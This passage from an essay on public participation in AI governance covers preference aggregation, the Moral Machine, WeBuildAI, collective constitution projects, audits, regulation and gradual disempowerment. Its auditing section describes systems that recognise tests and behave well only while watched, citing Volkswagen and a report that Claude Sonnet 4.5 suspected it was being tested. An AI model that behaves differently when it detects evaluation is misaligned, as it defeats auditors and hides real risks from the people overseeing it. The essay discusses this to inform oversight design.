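|---|---|---|
| Protect passengers | 60% and 60% | 60% |
| Minimise deaths | 40% and 100% | 70% |
| Minimise deaths, with jerky braking | 40% and 0% | 20% |

Training favours minimising deaths, although 60 percent of the raters prefer protecting passengers. The Borda count tends to favour options that few people rank low, so it is often a reasonable way to find a compromise. If the company leaves out the jerky option, however, protecting passengers wins by 60 to 40. Including an option that nobody ranks first reverses the result, which violates Arrow's last condition. Engineers who choose what to compare can therefore influence the outcome without meaning to.

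Raters can also influence the result by lying. If the riders claim to prefer the jerky version to ordinary death-minimising cars, the average for minimising deaths falls to 40 percent, the jerky version rises to 50, and protecting passengers wins with 60. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this incentive to misreport is a known weakness of the Borda count. Paid contractors may not care enough about the outcome to lie, but people who expect to live with it might.

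The rule also gives too little weight to strong preferences, because it counts how many options a person likes less and ignores how much less they like them. In the vote on swerving, a walker's loss of 4 would count the same as a loss of 1. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a college advice chatbot whose users are mostly well off. Most of them slightly prefer not to see information about a grant for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention it less, which badly hurts the few who depend on it. The researchers add that giving strong preferences full weight could also be dangerous, because it would favour whoever held the most extreme views.

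Their theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn at random and a reward model that can give any option any score. Real training only approximates these conditions. They also show that the result matches average benefit if people's disagreements follow the same random pattern for every option. In general, however, no method can reliably recover average benefit from comparisons alone, no matter how many it has.

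Siththaranjan and colleagues propose training the reward model to give each option a range of scores instead of one, so that developers can see where raters disagree. They tested this on a public data set in which some raters had judged which chatbot answers were more helpful and others which were less harmful. When they trained the model on only one kind of judgement, differences between the answers accounted for 89 or 77 percent of the variation in scores, depending on the kind. When they mixed the two, the figure was 53 percent. A cautious version, which marked down answers with a wide range of scores, scored the harmful answer higher in 13 percent of attempts to trick the chatbot, compared with 25 percent for an ordinary reward model. Its accuracy in judging helpfulness fell from 68 to 66 percent.

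This experiment mixed two sets of instructions, not two groups with opposing interests. A car company could use the method to learn that its raters disagree about swerving, but not to decide how much the 40 walkers' losses should count. Being cautious about disputed options is itself a choice, and it favours options that nobody strongly objects to.

### Can the public judge?

In *The Phantom Public*, the American journalist Walter Lippmann (1925) argued that ordinary people can't be informed enough to direct policy. Even an expert in medicine can't know enough to judge monetary policy. Lippmann thought the public should mainly act as a check on power, helped by experts who disagree in terms that others can follow. Rahwan accepts much of this but replies that Lippmann overlooks the public's part in shaping values. Experts can tell people what exercise does for their health, but they can't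 dictate what a society should care about.

The reply works only if the two kinds of question can be separated. People can't sensibly decide how much risk passengers should accept for pedestrians until they know how many pedestrians it would save, and in the surveys, approval of a sacrifice depended heavily on that number. A public body would have to give people the numbers before asking them, and people who distrust the body may reject its numbers. Dewey gave Lippmann a different, more hopeful answer in *The Public and Its Problems*, a series of lectures from 1926. He thought the main obstacle was a lack of community, not of information, and that people could overcome their ignorance and narrow self-interest by forming a democratic community, which can't be done with a questionnaire.

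### A contract nobody signed

An old objection to social contract theory is that nobody signed the contract. Most citizens were born under their government, though Rahwan describes modern governments as resting on mutual consent. A pedestrian likewise hasn't agreed to the rules of the driverless cars on her street, and she can't avoid them without staying indoors. Filling in a survey isn't agreement either, especially if the result goes against her.

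A claim that the public consented can shift blame away from companies. Ito suggested that if people felt they had enough say over driverless cars, the public might accept responsibility for the damage the cars cause, which would ease the companies' product liability problem. A company could then cite a poll in response to an injured pedestrian's complaint. Public input may justify a rule about swerving, but it doesn't show that the company built the car properly, and it is no reason to stop compensating people who are hurt.

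Others object that the loop already exists. Elected legislatures set traffic laws, agencies turn them into technical standards, and voters can replace the politicians. Rahwan largely concedes the point, writing that modern societies are in theory already machines of this kind. Himmelreich argues in *Against “Democratizing AI”* (2022) that involving more people in more decisions about AI would duplicate existing institutions and use up resources in ways that create new injustices. He would rather make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic.

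His case is strong for cars, because people already know which authorities deal with roads, and a separate "algorithmic contract" might confuse them about whom to hold responsible. *Democratizing AI from a Sociotechnical Perspective* counters that relying on outside political control underestimates how much AI influences democratic processes. That reply seems stronger for software that selects news than for software that brakes a car. *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons* (Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues, 2025) rejects eight common sceptical arguments as misconceptions, though it allows that democratizing AI may have drawbacks. *Achieving Ethical Algorithmic Behaviour in the Internet-of-Things* (Loke, 2019), a review of ways to make connected devices behave ethically, lists algorithmic social contracts alongside testing, built-in ethical rules and codes of conduct for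 developers, and suggests combining several approaches. A social contract is easier to defend as an addition to ordinary regulation than as a replacement for it.

Another objection is that some things shouldn't be put to a vote at all. A majority might accept cars that take less care around wheelchair users, but majority support wouldn't make the rule fair. Rahwan's scheme allows for this objection, since he wants the people affected to identify fundamental rights that the machine must respect. But if those people decide by majority, the rights protect nobody from the majority. A better arrangement would set certain limits in advance and let courts enforce them. For example, if no rule could increase anyone's yearly risk of death by more than 2 in a million, the swerving rule would fail however many riders voted for it. Someone would still have to choose that limit, but they could do so before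 knowing which groups it would protect.

None of these objections shows that a lone supervisor is enough. A person watching the fleet still can't learn from its behaviour how much a pedestrian's risk should count against a passenger's. The word "contract" is the weakest part of Rahwan's formula, because it implies a consent that polls and votes can't supply. A fleet needs something closer to a mandate, a rule set by a public body that has to defend it and can change it. Once that body has capped the risk to pedestrians and required the company to measure it, the supervisor's goal is about as settled as the pilot's, and the supervisor can block any software update that would exceed the cap.

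## Attempts to give the public a part in oversight, since 2018

A public body that wants to tell car makers how to divide risk between passengers and pedestrians first has to find out what people think. Since 2018, researchers and AI companies have published several attempts to find out, and some have built the answers into working software. The value of each attempt depends on whom the organisers asked, what the answers changed, and who checked the result.

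### Forty million decisions

In June 2016 Rahwan and his colleagues opened a website called the Moral Machine. It shows visitors a driverless car with failed brakes, which will kill one group of characters if it stays on course and another if it swerves. Visitors click on the outcome they prefer. After 13 dilemmas, the site shows how their choices compare with everyone else's.

The dilemmas vary nine factors, including the characters' number, age, sex and social status, whether they are people or pets, and whether they are crossing legally. Most dilemmas combine several factors at random, and there are about 26 million possible dilemmas. With responses to many of them, the researchers could estimate the effect of age separately from that of the other factors.

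*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Participants most strongly preferred to spare people over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The probability of sparing young characters was 0.49 higher than of sparing old ones, meaning participants spared the young about three times in four.

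The researchers sorted 130 countries into three clusters by their preferences. The preference for the young was much weaker in the "Eastern" cluster, which includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. It was stronger in the mostly Latin American "Southern" cluster, where people were less inclined to put humans before pets. Participants from poorer countries with weaker legal institutions were more forgiving of pedestrians who crossed illegally. These preferences mostly differed in strength, and the researchers concluded that the differences may not prevent agreement on rules for machines.

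Agreement among visitors wouldn't settle the matter either. In 2017 a German ethics commission said that cars must not distinguish between people by personal features such as age. Awad and colleagues didn't think governments had to follow the visitors' preferences instead, but they warned of a strong backlash when a car sacrifices children.

The visitors chose to take part, and the researchers concede that these volunteers may not represent their countries. A larger sample doesn't fix this. If 60 percent of the people who like such websites favour a rule, but only 45 percent of the whole population does, another ten million visitors will only make the estimate of 60 percent more precise.

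The design also forced people to choose whom to kill. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argued that this made people seem to want unequal treatment. When they let people say that the car should treat everyone equally, most did. The Moral Machine's figures are consistent with this. Suppose 49 percent of visitors always spared the young, and the other 51 percent ignored age and so spared them half the time. The young would then survive in $0.49 + 0.51 \times 0.5 = 74.5$ percent of dilemmas and the old in 25.5 percent, which gives the reported difference of 0.49, even though most visitors thought age shouldn't count. The experimenters replied that visitors who objected to using age could ignore it, and that the preference would have vanished if millions had done so, but it would vanish only if nearly everyone ignored age.

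The scenarios were also unrealistic because they assumed the car could always identify everyone and predict who would die. *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* recommends studying everyday choices instead, such as how aggressively a car should overtake. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* examines how debates built around these dilemmas give people problematic expectations of driverless cars.

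Carmakers and regulators didn't have to follow the answers people gave on the website, so there was no resulting system to check. Awad and colleagues hoped the experiment would prompt governments to hold proper public consultations.

### Models that vote on deliveries

The food charity 412 Food Rescue, in Pittsburgh, takes calls from shops and canteens with surplus food. A dispatcher decides which organisation should get each donation, and a volunteer delivers it. On a busy day a dispatcher handled more than 100 donations and often chose whichever recipient was convenient. As a result, 20 percent of the recipient organisations got 70 percent of the donations. Sending more food to poorer neighbourhoods might mean longer drives for volunteers, and the staff weren't sure how to balance the two.

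Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, asked the charity's staff, donors, volunteers and recipient organisations to settle this by building the algorithm themselves. It took a year and worked like this:

1. Each participant compared 40 to 50 pairs of imaginary recipients, which differed in such things as travel time, local poverty and how recently they had received food, and chose who should get the donation.
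2. A program learned from these choices how much weight the participant gave to each factor.
3. Fifteen participants also wrote a scoring rule by hand, compared it with the learned model, and kept whichever represented their views better. Ten chose the learned model.
4. For each donation, every participant's model ranks all the eligible recipients, and the Borda count combines the rankings.
5. A dispatcher sees the top twelve, with the reasons for each, and makes the final choice.

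The learned model gives recipient $x$ the score

$$\mu_i(x) = \beta_i^{\top} x$$

which means that it multiplies each factor by participant $i$'s weight for it and adds up the results. Suppose, with factors scaled from 0 to 1, that one pantry has poverty of 0.8 and travel time of 0.7, and another has 0.3 and 0.1. A participant who gives poverty a weight of 3 and travel time a weight of −2 scores them 1.0 and 0.7, and so prefers the poorer, more distant one. With weights of 2 and −3, the scores are −0.5 and 0.3, and the nearer pantry wins.

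The participants also decided how much each group's vote should count. All but one thought this should depend on the group's role, and the researchers averaged their proposals.

| Group | Models | Votes out of 100 | Votes per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The charity's staff | 3 | 46 | 15.3 |
| Recipient organisations | 8 | 24 | 3.0 |
| Volunteers | 6 | 19 | 3.2 |
| Donors | 6 | 11 | 1.8 |

Each staff member therefore had about five times the influence of someone from a recipient organisation. Participants wanted staff to have the most influence because staff knew the whole operation, and even the donors gave themselves little weight.

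The researchers ran the algorithm on 1,760 donations that dispatchers had already allocated in 2018. They measured inequality with the Gini index, which is 0 if every organisation gets the same number of donations and 100 if one gets them all. *WeBuildAI* gives these results:

| | Dispatchers | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index | 68 | 42 |
| Share going to the half of organisations that received least | about 5% | about 20% |
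| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

In the simulation, the algorithm distributed food more evenly and favoured poorer areas without making volunteers drive further. But the real dispatchers had to find an organisation that would take the food that day, and the simulation included only some of their constraints. The researchers compared the algorithm only with the dispatchers and with random choice, which had a Gini index of 32. A rule written by one thoughtful employee might have done as well, so the test doesn't show that the voting produced the improvement.

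Lee and colleagues thought it virtually impossible for a participant to gain by lying, because the same model would vote on many unpredictable donations. That seems too confident, because a pantry that serves 500 people could claim that size matters most and would benefit whenever food arrived.

Staff of the recipient organisations spoke on behalf of the people who eat the food, who took no part themselves. The charity had no contact details for these people, and they generally knew nothing about how the food reached them. The researchers planned to include them later. All but one of the participants were white. The researchers had checked the algorithm only against old records, so they also planned to test it in daily use.

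Building the models was useful in itself, because staff discovered that they disagreed about whether to favour large organisations, and one employee learned that volunteers cared less about long drives than she had assumed.

### A constitution from a thousand Americans

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked the public to write principles for Constitutional AI, a method in which a model is used to evaluate its own answers against a written list. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how 1,002 American adults proposed rules and voted on one another's. The sample matched the population by age, gender, income and region, but excluded people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because they had struggled with the task in a pilot.

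The participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers kept 275 statements after removing duplicates, nonsense, and any they considered offensive or irrelevant. They also dropped proposals such as "The AI should report illegal activity", because this kind of training couldn't make a model do that. The technical reason may have been right, but the developers were still deciding what people could vote on.

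A simple majority would have let the larger side write the constitution. The researchers therefore used software that groups people by how they vote. It found two groups, one nearly twice the size of the other. The score for statement $s$ was

$$\text{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

where GAC stands for group-aware consensus, and the formula multiplies together the estimated shares of each group $g$ that agree. The cutoff came out at 0.723. If everyone in the larger group and 70 percent of the smaller one support a statement, about 89 percent of all participants agree with it, but its score is only 0.70 and it fails. If 86 percent of each group support another statement, its score is 0.74 and it passes.

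*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls the process more democratic than the usual methods, but still "a kind of rule by the majority". The formula partly addresses this by letting either group block a statement, but it doesn't protect a minority that the software fails to identify as a group. For example, if wheelchair users are 2 percent of each group, they can't block anything. The formula also favours statements that hardly anyone disputes. Fewer than half of the 275 statements passed, and a rule about a real conflict between the two groups would usually have failed.

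Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's own. The public's model showed less bias on nine social dimensions and did equally well in tests of language and mathematics. On contentious topics, it tended to reframe the question positively instead of refusing. But the researchers had no direct measure of how well a model follows its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated whether a model trained this way follows any particular principle in its constitution.

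The public's model was an experiment, and Anthropic didn't replace Claude with it. But the company added one principle from the project, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution it used for Claude 3 in 2024. Anthropic said it had sought comments for its January 2026 constitution from experts in fields such as law, philosophy and theology.

### Ranking answers for OpenAI

In *Collective Constitutional AI*, people voted on general rules. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a study in which people instead ranked particular answers. About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, roughly a third of them in the United States, and all could read English. Each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each and explained the ranking.

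OpenAI compared the participants' views with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, by having a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Spec. The participants agreed with the model's ranking about 80 percent of the time and disagreed mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80 percent figure is hard to interpret because the model had also been trained on human preferences, which may account for some of the agreement.

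Researchers and a reasoning model then turned the disagreements into proposed changes. In one case, a researcher inferred that participants would want the model to recognise an indirect sign of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some proposals, deferred others and rejected the rest. They considered risks that participants hadn't been asked to weigh, such as a permissive rule helping someone manipulate voters on a large scale. OpenAI also said it was less likely to change the highest-ranking rules in the Spec.

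OpenAI didn't ask the participants afterward whether the proposals reflected what they meant, and it lists this among the study's limitations. It published the data, so outsiders can at least look for disagreements that the proposals left out. In a later post, *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI said it was still investing in such methods, but it didn't give the public a right to decide anything.

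### A machine that drafts agreements

Both projects collected individual opinions, but people sometimes change their minds when they learn why others disagree. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced the Habermas Machine, named after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher of public debate. More than 5,000 people in the United Kingdom took part in the experiments.

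Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a political question. A language model drafts several statements that the whole group might accept, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. A voting method uses these predicted rankings to select a winning statement. The members then criticise it, and the system uses their criticisms to write a new one.

Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time. The mediators were other participants, not professionals, so the result provides little evidence of how the machine compares with a trained mediator. Agreement within groups rose by about 8 percentage points after the discussion. The researchers found similar effects in a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the British population.

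The system can't check facts, so a group could agree on a false statement. The discussions had no effect on any law or product. A regulator could use the method to ask pedestrians and passengers for a rule about swerving, but it would have to promise beforehand what it would do with their answer.

### Consultation without power

In *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), Mona Sloane and colleagues warned of "participation-washing", in which organisations use participation to make their decisions look legitimate while keeping control of them. People may supply labour or opinions without gaining any say in whether a system should exist or who profits from it. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) found that participatory practice varied widely and lacked shared principles or accountability.

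The organisers have a partial answer. Huang and colleagues argue that people can accept a result they dislike if the procedure was fair, and that everyone in their process had an equal chance to propose and vote. They published the votes and the code so that others could criticise their choices. OpenAI describes its work as an early experiment and admits that a process with many automated parts may not be legitimate enough.

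Lee and colleagues distinguish mediated participation, in which people inform designers who keep full control, from direct participation, in which people's input goes straight into the algorithm and the organisation gives up some control. The charity's voting models are direct, at least until the dispatcher makes the final choice. The work at Anthropic and OpenAI was mediated, because each company could decline any change it didn't like.

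Mediated participation has some value. A company that learns what people object to may well fix it, and the reviewers may know about dangers that a survey participant doesn't. But it doesn't let the public do the job Rahwan gives them, which includes replacing those who govern badly, and none of the 1,000 people in either study could have stopped a release.

### Auditing what a system does

People who didn't help design a system may still be able to test it. Rahwan argues that auditors should judge an algorithm by its behaviour, as the law judges people. One of his examples is the work of Latanya Sweeney, who found, without needing to see the advertising system's code, that web searches for names common among African Americans brought up advertisements suggesting an arrest record.

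An auditor could test a hiring program by submitting the same 1,000 applications twice, changing only the names. If the program selects 300 of the first set and 250 of the second, the difference is 5 percentage points, about two and a half times what chance would typically produce. The auditor would have good evidence of discrimination without knowing how the program works.

Rahwan's warning about systems that recognise a test, as Volkswagen's cars did, applies here. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 percent of real cases, but recognises 80 percent of tests and behaves well in all of those. The auditor will measure a rate of 0.2 percent, and more tests of the same kind won't correct the error.

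This problem is no longer only hypothetical. In 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes said during safety tests that it was probably being tested. When researchers suppressed the model's internal signs of this suspicion, it misbehaved somewhat more often in some tests. Unlike the Volkswagens, the model had not been programmed to cheat.

Other programs could do some of the continuous monitoring that Rahwan recommends. He cites a proposal by Amitai and Oren Etzioni for "oversight programs" that monitor AI systems in operation, and suggests that such a program could measure the bias of a news filter and raise an alarm if the bias passes a threshold. Monitoring a chatbot this way requires access to private conversations and company records, which outsiders can get only if the developer agrees or a law requires it.

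### Who can compel a change

The European Commission has the strongest outside power over general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and agents. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for them. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and order a provider to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

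The Commission can therefore compel a change, but only to enforce what the act requires, such as assessing and reducing serious risks. It couldn't fine OpenAI for rejecting a proposal that most survey participants supported. Companies that build products on a model can complain to the Commission about the model's provider, and a panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to a danger. The public has indirect influence, through the governments and the parliament that made the law.

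Illinois law requires developers to undergo outside audits, which would otherwise be voluntary. Someone with legal authority has to act on an auditor's report before it changes a model, and whether the public benefits depends on how much of the report people can see.

The developers' own pledges are weaker. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to letting outside evaluators work inside it. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators who see a company's daily work are much harder to fool than auditors who visit to run a set of tests. But a pledge doesn't give evaluators the power to stop a release, and a company can withdraw its pledge.

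On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, though Trump called it morally binding. An outside auditor who finds a serious fault can tell the company, which then decides what to do.

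### When institutions need people less

Even a law that gives the public real power needs a government with some reason to uphold it. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could weaken that reason without any machine rebelling or anyone seizing power. Governments serve people partly because they need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and companies do so partly because they need workers and customers. People who are unhappy can strike, refuse to cooperate or leave.

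If AI does most of the work that people do now, institutions will depend less on people. A state that gets its revenue from taxing AI companies can ignore its citizens more easily than one that taxes wages, as some governments with large oil revenues do. Companies could use their wealth to influence the rules, and AI-generated media could influence what people want from those rules. Each of these changes would make the others harder to resist. Votes and surveys might continue, but the people who run institutions would risk less by ignoring them.

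Some critics reply that loyal AI systems would solve the problem, because a citizen whose AI adviser understands tax law and reads every proposed regulation could defend her interests better than most people can today. Kulveit and colleagues don't think loyalty to individual users is enough, because competition can still push everyone towards a result that none of them wants. A company that keeps people in charge of its decisions may lose to one that doesn't, even if both have perfectly obedient AI systems.

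Another reply is that rights can outlast economic usefulness. Pensioners no longer work, yet they have a great deal of political influence in many democracies. But they vote alongside workers, many of whom expect to draw a pension themselves. Norway is a better example for the critics, since it became rich from oil and remained a democracy. But it had already had a parliament for about 150 years when it found the oil, so its example is most encouraging for countries that establish strong public control before they stop needing people's work.
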